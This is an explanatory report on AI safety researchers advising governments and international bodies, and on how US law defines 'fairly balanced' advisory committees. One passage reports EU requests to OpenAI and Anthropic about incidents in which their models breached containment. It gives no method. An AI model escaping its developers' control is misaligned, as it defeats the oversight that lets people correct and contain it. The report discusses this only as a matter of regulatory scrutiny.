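# AI safety experts as advisers to governments and international bodies, and the dispute over balance in expert advice

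## What do AI advisers do, and what could it mean for them to be balanced?

AI advisers are experts who advise governments and international organisations on what current AI systems can do, what harm they could cause, and which rules or tests might help. Some sit on panels that meet a few times a year, and others take jobs inside government. Many are AI safety researchers, who mostly work at university centres, non-profit institutes or AI companies and study how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Such researchers now help lead a 40-member United Nations panel and a 60-member European Union panel, and some have worked in the US government's centre for testing AI models. Critics say this makes official advice one-sided, in its politics or in its view of how dangerous AI is. Whether the critics are right depends partly on an adviser's job and partly on what "balanced"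 means.

### Advising, staffing and deciding

An advisory committee is a group, at least partly from outside government, that gives advice but does not make the decision. The UN panel is a clear example. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the resolution that created the panel, requires it to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel has no regulatory powers, as the United Nations' *FAQ* on it confirms, so a government can ignore a report it dislikes.

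Experts can also work for a government as staff, as they do at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the US Commerce Department that tests new AI models. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) uses an even newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff have superiors, who decide whether to release their findings to the public. By November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House.

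Officials with legal powers make the decisions. For example, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able since 2 August 2026 to inspect AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

One episode that autumn involved all three jobs. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. The office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about recent incidents in which the companies had lost control of models. Members of the EU's Scientific Panel supplied some of the questions, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to account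 for every case in which a model breached containment and say what they had changed since. The panel can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, but the Commission doesn't have to act on it, according to the Commission's *Article 90* page. Only the Commission can impose penalties, but the panel can influence what it looks at, so people have reason to care who sits on the panel.

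One person can hold two of these jobs. In September 2026 the British government made Jade Leung both vice-chair of the AI Security Institute, its model-testing body, and security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The distinction still matters in law because the main US rule on balance, in the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), applies to committees with at least one member from outside the federal government but not to ordinary hiring. A testing centre whose employees all think alike therefore does not breach it.

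### Members who speak for themselves and members who speak for others

A member who serves in a personal capacity is an individual expert and does not speak for any government, employer or interest group, while a representative member speaks for a named interest, such as an industry or a union.

In the US, most committee members who are not representatives serve as special government employees, who are outsiders working for the government for at most 130 days in any 365, under lighter ethics rules than full staff. The Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023), explains that they must use their own best judgement and disclose their finances. The government invites representatives to give a partial view, so they need not disclose their finances, and agencies do not review them for conflicts of interest.

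The European Commission's *Establishing horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) draws a similar line between individuals who act "independently and in the public interest", individuals who represent an interest shared by several organisations, and organisations that hold a seat in their own name. Anyone applying for an independent seat must file a declaration of interests listing jobs, funding and holdings that could affect their advice. If officials find a conflict, they can reject the applicant, bar them from certain discussions or, after consulting the organisations concerned, appoint them as a representative instead. A salary from an AI company can therefore disqualify someone from an independent seat, though it is quite normal for a representative.

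All 60 members of the EU's Scientific Panel serve in a personal capacity. Organised interests have a separate body, the Advisory Forum, whose 174 members come from industry, civil society and academia, as MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported. Someone who looks only at the panel and finds few people from companies has therefore missed the industry members of the forum.

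Members who serve in a personal capacity still have employers, though. Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for big US technology firms. For this reason, Oweke doubts in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* whether the panel can be kept free of industry influence.

### Why governments look outside

Governments set up advisory committees to obtain expertise they lack, to air controversial questions, and to spare their own staff some work. Their lack of expertise is acute in AI. The people who best understand the most capable models mostly work for the companies that build them, and a few institutes and university groups do much of the independent work on how such models fail. Industry also funds much AI research, and Oweke argues that this tilts the field towards commercial uses and away from the study of AI's effects on society.

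It is therefore easiest to ask the companies, which are glad to advise. An essay in UnHerd (2025) attributed their standing in Washington partly to lobbying money and partly to their availability as "experts", who are often lobbyists in practice. The alternative is to ask academics and non-profit researchers, who usually have less money at stake but have funders and convictions of their own. The same people also keep appearing. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks that some 30 governments back. More than 2,600 people applied for the UN panel's 40 seats, but there are probably far fewer candidates who know the most advanced models well and have no stake in them.

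### The camps of opinion

Those most worried about catastrophic risk think advanced AI could escape human control or help someone cause mass casualties. They tend to favour testing before release, international agreements and, if necessary, slower development. In July 2026 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) reported 1,324 signatories.

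Others worry most about existing harms, such as those from discriminatory hiring or policing software, deepfakes, surveillance, and chatbots that mislead people. They want rules for the systems now in use, and some think that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the people AI is hurting today. This camp is often called "AI ethics", and the first "AI safety". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) found that the perceived conflict between the two affects how much people in the field trust one another, and they warned against treating it as us against them.

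A third group fears that regulation will slow progress, stifle useful inventions, and protect large firms, which can afford lawyers, from start-ups, which cannot. Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, call these people "AI regulation skeptics". Perault is head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and argues the sceptics' case. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* gives a less flattering account, in which the prospect of revenue drives part of the debate.

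People who put national security first see AI as a source of military and economic power, and China as the rival to beat. They support limits on what China can buy. They often sound like the opponents of regulation, but the two groups can quickly come to disagree. In June 2026 the US government asked companies, through an executive order, to give it access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users until the controls ended on 30 June.

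Finally, some doubt that the extreme risks are real. They regard AI as an ordinary, if important, technology whose effects will depend on costs, markets and how people choose to use it. The Internet Governance Project holds a similar view. It treats AI as one part of a wider digital economy and prefers reports of actual use to "hopes and fears".

These groupings are loose, and many people fit two of them. Doubting extreme risk is a belief about facts, while opposing regulation is a view about policy. One researcher can think catastrophe quite likely and still expect government rules to make things worse, while another can think it far-fetched and want strict rules against biased software.

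### Why left and right are poor guides

In 2024 Mehlman and Perault pointed to a British parliamentary report that cited both Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder is an outspoken libertarian, and the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group with ties to the Democratic left. Despite their different politics, both feared that big AI companies would cite remote dangers to win rules that suited them.

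Recent American positions on AI don't always follow party lines. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) describes a conservative group, led by a veteran of the Tea Party movement, that protests against data centres while people close to the Trump administration disown it. In New York, a centrist Democratic governor and a progressive state senator disagree over how long to halt data-centre building. Elizabeth Warren, a progressive senator, and Josh Hawley, a populist Republican, signed a joint letter on data centres' energy use, and a House committee passed an AI security bill by 29 votes to none, according to Penta Group's *Both parties agree on AI just not why*. Leicht notes in *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* that the right's support for small government conflicts with its distrust of technology companies and its wish to protect American jobs.

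However, most of this evidence is about energy, land and surveillance. It shows that AI divides the parties internally, but it shows much less about who believes in catastrophic risk. But Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that President Trump's order of December 2025 against state AI laws "clarified the ideological alignments". If they are right, party will predict views on AI better than it used to.

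### Four meanings of balance

Viewpoint balance consists of political balance, which is a range of parties or ideologies among a panel's members, and technical balance, which is a range of views on how AI works and how dangerous it is. A panel can have one without the other because views on AI do not divide along party lines.

Balance by interest concerns whom members work for or represent, such as industry, civil society or academia. It is the oldest of the four concerns in the American rules. When Congress passed FACA, it suspected that advisory committees had "an undue industry bias", according to the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989). European campaigners have asked for a similar balance, which ALTER-EU's *How to improve troubled 'Expert Groups'* (2016) describes as an even split between economic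 and non-economic interests among the members who represent someone.

The last meaning is balance by country and sex, which is the easiest to count. The UN panel has 19 women and 21 men and may have no more than two members of any one nationality. The EU panel's limit is three, and the Commission preferred the under-represented sex when candidates were equally qualified, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. The UN resolution also calls for a mix of disciplines, but it has no requirement about members' politics or their views on AI risk. FACA requires a fair balance of "points of view" but does not specify which ones count.

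A panel can be balanced in some ways and not in others. Suppose a minister appoints six women and six men, each from a different country. Four work for companies, four for universities and four for charities. The panel is balanced by country, sex and institutional interest. But it is unbalanced in its politics and its views on AI risk, since ten of the twelve members vote for parties of the left and eleven think AI could well escape human control.

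After complaints, the minister replaces four left-wing members with four right-wing ones who are just as worried about AI. The members are now split six to six on politics but still eleven to one on the danger from AI. Suppose the minister had instead evened out opinion on the danger by replacing five worried academics and charity workers with five doubters from AI companies. Industry would then hold nine of the twelve seats.

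An even split, such as six against six, is not necessarily the right target. If the evidence clearly favours one view, an even split creates false balance by giving a weakly supported view the same weight as a well-supported one. People can at least agree on what to count when balancing advisers by country or sex, but balancing them by opinion about AI risk requires someone to judge first how well supported each opinion is. The experts best placed to make that judgment are the ones whose selection is in dispute.

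### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

- 2018: The European Commission appoints a High-Level Expert Group on AI with 52 members. The US Congress creates the National Security Commission on AI.
- October 2023: The UN Secretary-General convenes an advisory body on AI, which in 2024 proposes a permanent scientific panel.
- November 2023: Governments at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain, commission what becomes the International AI Safety Report. The US announces its AI Safety Institute.
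- January 2025: Bengio and colleagues publish the first full International AI Safety Report.
- June 2025: The US Commerce Department renames the AI Safety Institute CAISI.
- 26 August 2025: The UN General Assembly creates the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.
- February and March 2026: The General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members for three years. They elect Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.
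- 1 June 2026: The Commission announces the EU's Scientific Panel and Advisory Forum in the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).
- July 2026: Chris Fall resigns as director of CAISI after three months, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*.
- October 2026: A new White House task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, gets 120 days to report, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

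## By what routes do AI safety researchers enter US government service?

AI safety researchers can work for or advise the US government by six main routes. FACA requires fair balance only for advisory committees, which are in the first row of the table.

| Route | Who chooses | Who pays | How long | Ethics rules | Balance requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee | Usually the head of the agency | The agency, or nobody | As the agency decides | Lighter staff rules for independent experts, few for representatives | Yes |
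| Special government employee outside a committee | The agency or the White House | The government, an outside employer, or both | Up to 130 days a year | Lighter staff rules | No |
| Loan from a university or non-profit | The agency, if the lender and the researcher agree | The agency, the lender, or both | Up to two years, plus two more | Most staff rules | No |
| Placement fellowship | The fellowship organisation, then the host office | Usually the fellowship organisation | One or two years | Depends on the fellow's legal status | No |
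| Ordinary hiring | The agency | The agency | Fixed term or open-ended | Full staff rules | No |
| Testimony and replies to consultations | A congressional committee picks witnesses, and anyone can reply to a consultation | Nobody, or the researcher's employer | One hearing or document | No staff rules | No |

### A committee nomination from start to finish

Suppose the Commerce Department wants a committee on testing AI models, and a university researcher who studies how models deceive people wants a seat. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) doesn't specify how agencies must appoint members, so the department has a lot of freedom in choosing them.

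When an agency creates an advisory committee on its own authority, it starts with a membership balance plan, which states how it will achieve a balanced committee. According to the Congressional Research Service, the plan must describe where officials will look for candidates, who will check the committee for balance, and which categories of member they will consider, such as people with a certain expertise or from a certain industry. It may also give the rough number of seats for each category. If Congress or the president orders the agency to create the committee, the law or order sets the mix of members, and the plan is optional.

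Next, the department will probably publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, inviting nominations. The notice is optional, and some committees fill their seats without one. Members of Congress, officials, professional societies, past and present committee members and the general public can nominate candidates, so the researcher could ask a colleague to nominate her.

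Officials then vet the candidates and decide whether each would serve as a special government employee or as a representative, based partly on whether the person will be paid and whether they will speak for the government. Our researcher would be a special government employee, so she would have to disclose her finances. If she held shares in an AI company, she and the ethics officials would need to agree on how to handle the conflict of interest.

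The Commerce Secretary makes the final choice, or can delegate it to another official, unless a law or presidential order gives it to someone else. FACA doesn't require the Secretary to pick anyone the public nominated.

A committee like this normally expires after two years unless the department renews it. To renew it, officials must submit a balance plan again, and they can change the mix of members when they do. They might keep the researcher, or decide they have enough academics and give her seat to someone from industry.

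### Special government employees and the day limit

Agencies and the White House can also appoint special government employees as individual advisers, with no committee involved. Their most valuable exemption from the ethics rules lets them accept a salary from someone else for their government work, which is a crime for regular federal employees. A university or company can therefore keep paying an expert who spends two days a week in Washington. Congress created the category in 1962 because the old conflict-of-interest laws treated part-time advisers like full-time officials, which led qualified people to keep turning down seats on advisory committees.

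In return, the work must be temporary, so the U.S. Code limits it to 130 days a year. The agency applies the limit in advance by estimating in good faith how many days the person will work over the coming year. Cusick (2007), then head of the government's ethics office, explained in *Counting Days of Service for Special Government Employees* that this estimate settles the person's status for the whole year, even if they end up working more than 130 days. For the next year, the agency has to make a new estimate, which should take the previous year into account.

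Cusick also said that any paid work counts as a full day, even if it takes ten minutes on a Sunday. Advisers need not count a day for unpaid paperwork, a two-sentence email or fifteen minutes of reading, but they should normally count a day on which they send many unpaid messages.

Committee members who meet a few times a year will not come close to 130 days of service, so a lower threshold of 60 days could matter more to them. Those who have served no more than 60 days in the past year face looser limits on representing others before the government. For this threshold, agencies count the days actually worked.

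David Sacks got much closer to the main limit. Sacks is a venture capitalist, not an AI safety researcher, and kept both his job at the investment firm Craft Ventures and some AI investments while he was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He started work on about 20 January 2025. In a letter that eight members of Congress signed, Senator Warren's office (2025) worked out when he would have reached the limit:

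- If he worked every calendar day, his 130th day was 29 May 2025.
- If he worked every business day, it was 25 July.
- By the date of the letter, 17 September, 167 business days had passed. To stay within the limit without working weekends, he must have taken at least 167 − 130 = 37 of them off.

Over a full year, 130 days is two and a half days a week. Craft Ventures said Sacks was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House said it counted only the days he worked as AI and crypto adviser. The public had no list of those days, so the letter asked whether he had also taken meetings and answered emails for the White House while in California. Under Cusick's guidance, a single short email wouldn't have counted as a day, but a morning of calls probably would have.

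Sacks left the post in March 2026, about 14 months after he started. According to QOSHE's *David Sacks says he's no longer White House AI, crypto czar*, he told Bloomberg that he had "used up" the 130 days. He could stay that long because the limit applies to days worked and, as The Daily Signal reported, his were not consecutive. If he worked 130 days in all, he averaged about two a week.

However, his explanation doesn't fit a count that restarts every January. Only 71 calendar days passed between 20 January and the end of March 2026, so he could not have used up a new allowance of 130 days. His count must have included days from 2025, covering either his whole appointment or the previous 365 days.

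It is also unclear what would have happened if he had exceeded the limit. Under Cusick's rule, he would have kept his status until the year ended, as long as the original estimate was honest. The limit therefore mainly constrains what an agency plans, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the plan was realistic.

### Loans from universities and non-profits

An agency that wants an outside expert full time can borrow one under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Congress passed the law mainly to strengthen state and local governments by sending them federal experts. But according to *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024), federal agencies were using it to bring people in within about five years of its passage.

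The agency starts the process and signs a written agreement with the lender. It doesn't need approval from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, according to that office's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* page. A loan can last two years and be extended by up to two more. The agency can pay all, some or none of the cost. The guidance recommends that the organisation that benefits more should pay more, but a non-profit can legally cover the whole salary of someone who works in a federal office.

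To be eligible, researchers must have worked in a career position for at least 90 days at the organization lending them. The rules also exclude students who work as research or teaching assistants. Universities qualify as lenders automatically, but an independent institute must show that it is a non-profit and have a federal agency certify it first. AI companies therefore can't lend their staff this way. An institute's certification is permanent, and other agencies can rely on it.

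Researchers on loan are subject to most of the conflict-of-interest laws that bind regular staff. They must stay out of any matter in which their home organisation has a financial interest. A researcher on loan to CAISI from an institute that sells tests of AI models could not help CAISI decide whether to buy those tests. But she could argue for the institute's view of how dangerous AI is, because the law covers financial interests, not opinions. She could also lead a project, but she could not rate or discipline the agency's employees.

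The Office of Personnel Management complains that agencies don't use such loans enough, but Cui and colleagues found them throughout the government. In 2022 borrowed staff filled nearly one in eight full-time-equivalent positions at the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research. The Biden administration's National AI Director was also on loan. Cui and colleagues think a borrowed leader with powers that normally require Senate confirmation raises harder questions than a borrowed statistician evaluating a programme.

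In early 2023 Senator Chuck Grassley began reviewing the loans after Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was helping to fund jobs in the Biden administration. Grassley feared conflicts of interest. Cui and colleagues share some of the concern but argue that agencies often can't get technical experts any other way, and that governing with borrowed staff is "vastly superior to not governing at all". This is a good argument for the loans, but it doesn't justify failing to disclose who pays for them.

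### Fellowships

Some non-profits recruit people, train them and find them jobs in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs on philanthropic money, focuses on AI and biotechnology. It has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and planned to place another 35 in 2026. Some fellows went to think tanks, so the number who have worked in government is lower. *Applications are now open for the 2025 Horizon Fellowship cohort* lists the Defense Department, the White House, the Commerce Department and Senate committees among the places that have taken fellows.

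Horizon chooses the fellows, but it can't force an office to accept one. The 2026 fellows trained part time from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write policy memos. In April and May, Horizon introduced them to possible hosts. Most fellows can choose between several offers, according to Opportunity Desk. The jobs are full time and last one or two years. Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship* page lists the pay as $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows. The host office can get an AI specialist without paying a salary, which probably appeals to congressional offices on tight budgets.

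The ethics rules that apply to fellows depend on how the host takes them on, because "fellow" is not a legal status. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flexible Hiring Options for Federal Managers* (2023) points agencies to staff loans under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and to Schedule A(r), an authority for hiring fellows. Fellows in Congress come under House or Senate rules.

This model predates Horizon. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress since 1973 and later added federal agencies. Its placements usually last a year. TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016. Neither program was set up to deal with AI safety, but researchers in the field can apply to both.

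The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that works on science policy, runs an AI safety fellowship that doesn't place anyone in an agency or in Congress. More than 3,700 people applied, according to the federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). Its *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* advert describes fellows as part-time affiliates of the federation who work about five hours a week from 30 September 2026 to 28 February 2027, for a stipend of $5,000. Each fellow writes a memo on a problem in AI safety and tries to persuade officials to adopt the solution.

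This programme counts as informal advice, but it may lead to government jobs later because the federation wants people with little policy experience and introduces them to policymakers. The number of applicants shows how many people want to influence AI policy, even for a few hours a week and little pay.

### Ordinary hiring

Agencies can hire AI safety researchers as regular employees. Regular employees face the strictest ethics rules and can't keep an outside salary for their government work, so someone from an AI company may have to accept a large pay cut.

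The government has trouble finding enough technical staff. At a graduation for the government's early-career technology fellowship, Scott Kupor, the head of the Office of Personnel Management, said that the government "has starved for talent" (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). In 2023, White House officials described workforce problems as one of the biggest obstacles to carrying out President Biden's executive order on AI.

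Staff jobs aren't always secure, especially at the top. The White House pushed out Collin Burns as head of CAISI after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

### Informal advice

Researchers can also advise the government without joining it. Congressional committees invite experts to testify, and the majority party usually chooses most of the witnesses. Agencies often ask for written comments on their plans, and anyone can reply. People who testify or comment aren't government employees, so they don't have to sell shares or stay out of matters that affect their employer.

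In February 2025 the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and the Federation of American Scientists submitted some. When the plan came out that July, the federation recognised several of its own ideas in it, including more research on how AI models work internally and a set of tools to help agencies buy AI. This overlap doesn't prove that officials took the ideas from the federation, since others may have suggested the same things. The federation also criticised the plan's proposal to withhold some federal AI money from states whose AI rules the administration considered obstructive.

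The federation has also published a memo on the June 2026 executive order that asks companies for early access to advanced models. The order has the National Security Agency help set the classified tests for these models and lets the agency's director decide which models meet the threshold. The memo proposes that federally funded research centres carry out the tests instead, at a cost of roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year. Officials can adopt or ignore such a proposal, and they don't have to seek an opposing one.

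### What the balance requirement leaves out

FACA covers only groups with an outside member, so whether it applies to a group of researchers can depend on whether the agency employs them. Suppose an agency wants advice from five researchers who all think AI is likely to escape human control. If it invites them to meet monthly as an outside committee, it has to explain how the membership is fairly balanced. If it appoints them to full-time posts on two-year loans, they become federal employees for that period, and the agency should be able to put them in one working group without having to explain its balance.

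The full-time group would probably have more influence, because its members could design tests, read confidential documents and talk to the officials in charge every day, while the committee would send in a report now and then. A fellow who drafts bills for a senator would probably also have more influence than the committee. Nobody has measured how much influence each route gives researchers, but committees probably account for a small part of the total.

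Sacks's career in government fits this view. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described him as one of the main architects of the administration's AI agenda, and WDEZ noted that he presided over a loosening of restrictions on AI chip shipments to China. He had that influence as a White House adviser, a job with no balance requirement. After he left, he turned to co-chairing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which, as an advisory committee, must have a fairly balanced membership.

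## What does US law require when it says a committee must be "fairly balanced"?

The law sets few measurable requirements. Under FACA, a committee's members must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and the balance must also suit "the functions to be performed by the advisory committee". Congress defined neither phrase. Judges have mostly intervened only when an agency excluded all but one perspective or appointed people without the relevant expertise, and some judges think the courts should not intervene at all.

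### Points of view and functions

The clause, 5 U.S.C. § 1004(b)(2), covers both the points of view represented on a committee and the work the committee has to do. Judges tend to read the two together, since a committee that checks the statistics in a study needs fewer perspectives than one that recommends who should pay for a new policy.

A 1983 case shows that a committee's function can justify drawing its members from one group. President Reagan had set up a survey of federal spending and staffed its committee with business people. Anti-hunger campaigners sued, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found no fault with the membership. The president had wanted people who knew how to run large organisations cheaply, and the committee had them (Smith 2008, *Cpath v. Office of US Trade*).

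The first half is hard to apply because officials can't directly observe candidates' views. Judge Harry Edwards of the D.C. Circuit wrote in 1989 that Congress expected people to infer a member's viewpoint from their background and job, and did not want courts to examine each member's opinions. Such inferences work fairly well for industry, since someone who works for a food company will probably favour food companies, but less well for AI, where two researchers at the same university can disagree completely about whether AI could escape human control.

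### Why Congress chose vague words

By 1970 advisory committees had multiplied. According to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024), a House committee complained that the government had no overall policy on when advisory committees were worth the time and money. Congress also suspected industry bias, and one House report described a meeting that only industry representatives had attended.

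Some early proposals set quotas for committee membership. Walters (2012), in *The Justiciability of Fair Balance under the Federal Advisory Committee Act*, describes a bill from Senator Metcalf that would have reserved a third of each committee's seats for members of the public from outside industry. Congress considered quotas but dropped them, so the law gives judges no number to apply. Negotiators from the House and Senate settled on the present wording without explaining it, and President Nixon signed the law on 6 October 1972.

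### The regulation before and after December 2025

The General Services Administration (GSA) writes the regulation on advisory committees, 41 CFR part 102-3. In April 2024 it revised the regulation for the first time since 2001, according to GSA's *Updated rule modernizes Federal Advisory Committee Management processes*. GSA told agencies to identify the people a committee's likely advice would affect. It also encouraged them to look for members with relevant "lived experience" and to seek nominations from underserved communities.

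At that time, an agency that created a committee by choice still had to submit a membership balance plan. In its October 2024 guidance, *Preparing Membership Balance Plans*, GSA asked agencies to describe their search for candidates and the categories of member, and to explain how they had decided which points of view the committee needed, what criteria they would use to choose among candidates, and how they would balance any subcommittees. Too many or too few members with one interest could make a committee unbalanced, but the agency did not need equal numbers from each side.

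In April 2025, GSA announced in *Federal Management Regulation; Federal Advisory Committee Management; Planned Revision* (2025) that it would rewrite these rules to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The new version took effect on 16 December 2025 through GSA's *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration’s Deregulatory Priorities* (2025). GSA did not ask for public comments first, because it classed the change as a matter of agency management and public property.

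The current regulation, *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025), doesn't mention membership balance plans, so agencies creating or renewing a committee no longer have to submit the plan that the Congressional Research Service described in 2023. They must instead publish an explanation of why they need the committee, including their criteria for choosing members with the right expertise and a fair balance. This must appear in the Federal Register, normally at least a week before they file the committee's charter, its founding document. Agencies "should" also consider which groups the advice could affect and search widely for candidates. The regulation no longer refers to lived experience or underserved communities.

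The new rule is looser, but outsiders can still compare the published criteria with the people the agency then appoints.

Both the old plan and the new explanation apply only to committees that agencies create by choice. The government had 1,021 advisory committees in the 2023 fiscal year. Laws required 58% of them and presidential orders another 3%, so agencies chose to create the other 39%, or roughly 400. FACA's balance clause covers all 1,021, even where a law or order sets the mix of members.

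For example, a 2009 law gave the Food and Drug Administration's tobacco committee nine voting members: seven health professionals, one government employee and one member of the public. The tobacco industry got three nonvoting seats. Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, still objected to four of the voting members because they had been expert witnesses against tobacco companies and consultants to firms that sell products for quitting smoking.

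### How to get advice without a committee

FACA covers groups that give collective advice, and its exemptions leave officials plenty of other ways to consult people. Suppose the Commerce Department wants advice on testing AI models but doesn't want to balance a committee. It has at least five options:

- **Hold a workshop.** Twenty researchers can each give their own opinion, as long as the group doesn't meet regularly and make joint recommendations.
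- **Meet an existing group.** Officials can talk to a trade association or campaign group that already has a position.
- **Ask its own staff.** A group made up only of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees is exempt. Special government employees do not normally count as either, so a group that includes them is usually covered.
- **Ask the National Academies.** These are private bodies of distinguished scientists and engineers that often advise the government. Their committees follow separate rules, and the department can't control them.
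- **Use a subcommittee.** A subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee is generally exempt. However, if the parent will adopt its advice without further discussion, its meetings must follow the same rules on openness as the parent's.

FACA doesn't apply to the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve. The director of national intelligence can also exempt a committee that the director's office sets up or uses, if the director determines that national security prevents the committee from complying. This could matter for AI because the current director, Jay Clayton, also leads the White House's AI task force.

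The workshop is probably the easiest of these to abuse. If the same eight researchers come back every month and officials treat their shared conclusions as a recommendation, the department in effect has an advisory committee. But outsiders could complain only if they found out about the meetings.

### Who can sue

Anyone who wants a court to enforce the balance clause must first show that the imbalance has harmed them. Several courts have accepted that a group is harmed if a committee's work directly affects it and the agency denies it a voice. A candidate can have a right to fair consideration, though nobody is entitled to a seat.

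The court must also decide whether it can review the agency's choice. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, courts leave a decision to the agency if the statute gives them no meaningful standard for judging it. Judges have disagreed for decades about whether "fairly balanced" is such a standard.

The best-known clash came in the D.C. Circuit in 1989, in the case for which Edwards wrote. The Agriculture Department had set up a committee on food safety whose 18 members included six people from the food industry and two from research firms. A consumer group complained that nobody on it represented consumers. The three judges wrote three opinions:

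- Judge Silberman said the courts could not review the question. Officials would have to choose among a practically endless number of viewpoints, and he thought that choice was political. Even "consumer representative" was a loaded term to him, since it usually meant someone who wanted more regulation, although opponents of regulation also claim to help consumers.
- Judge Friedman reviewed the committee and approved it. Its work was highly technical, so it could be balanced without a consumer advocate.
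- Judge Edwards said the courts could review balance and had a duty to do so, even if the standard was imprecise.

The consumer group lost two to one, but two of the three judges treated balance as something a court could review. Lower courts in Washington still often followed the third judge, Silberman, who did not.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, took the other side in *Cargill v. United States* (1999), agreeing that it could review balance. The committee in that case was advising on a study of miners' exposure to diesel exhaust, and critics of the study wanted mine management represented on it. The challengers still lost, because the court saw scientific peer review as politically neutral work that didn't need mine managers. Walters calls this rather dismissive, since the study could lead to new rules for mines. The court did warn that giving a committee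 new functions could make it unbalanced, even if its members stayed the same.

In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, agreed with Silberman. Public health groups had asked for seats on committees that advise the government on trade and received no reply. Smith, writing for the court, held that neither FACA nor the trade law gave judges a way to decide whether adding a public health expert would produce the right balance. But he called the holding "narrow" and left open whether courts could review other kinds of committee.

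### A commission with only police and prosecutors

Challengers had more success in 2020. Attorney General William Barr had created a commission on policing with 18 members, all current or former law enforcement officials. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, sent a letter asking him to add civil rights leaders, public health experts and academics. The commission's leaders acknowledged the letter but did not respond to the request, and the fund sued.

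The government barely defended the commission's membership. It argued instead that courts couldn't review balance and that the commission fell under an exemption for meetings between federal, state and local officials. In *NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund, Inc. v. Barr*, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both arguments. The exemption covers meetings held solely to discuss how to run existing shared programmes, but the commission was studying almost everything about American policing. He ordered the commission to stop work and publish nothing until it complied with FACA.

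Bates also concluded that most appeals courts that had considered the question thought judges could review a committee's balance, including the First Circuit, which had said so earlier that year. Only the Ninth Circuit had refused, and only for trade committees.

The new regulation weakens one of his two arguments. That argument relied on the duty to submit a balance plan and on a list of factors in an appendix, such as the need for "divergent points of view". Both have since disappeared. His other argument was that the words of the Act are clear enough for extreme cases, and a regulation can't change those words. If a secretary announced that only one point of view was welcome, a judge could see the problem from the Act alone.

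### Walters's alternative

Walters thinks judges have focused on the wrong thing. They count members, become uncomfortable deciding which interests deserve seats, and then defer to the agency. This also creates a bad incentive for agencies to stay vague, because an agency that defines balance for its committee gives opponents something to sue over.

He proposes that courts judge balance by a committee's discussions instead of its membership. A plaintiff would have to argue that the committee had ignored a mainstream view. The judge would identify the subject, work out the main positions on it, and read the minutes and reports to see whether the members had seriously considered those positions. Courts already do something similar when they check whether an agency has answered important public comments on a new regulation. Under this approach, a committee made up entirely of people like the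 consumer campaigner Ralph Nader could be fairly balanced if its members seriously considered the other side's views.

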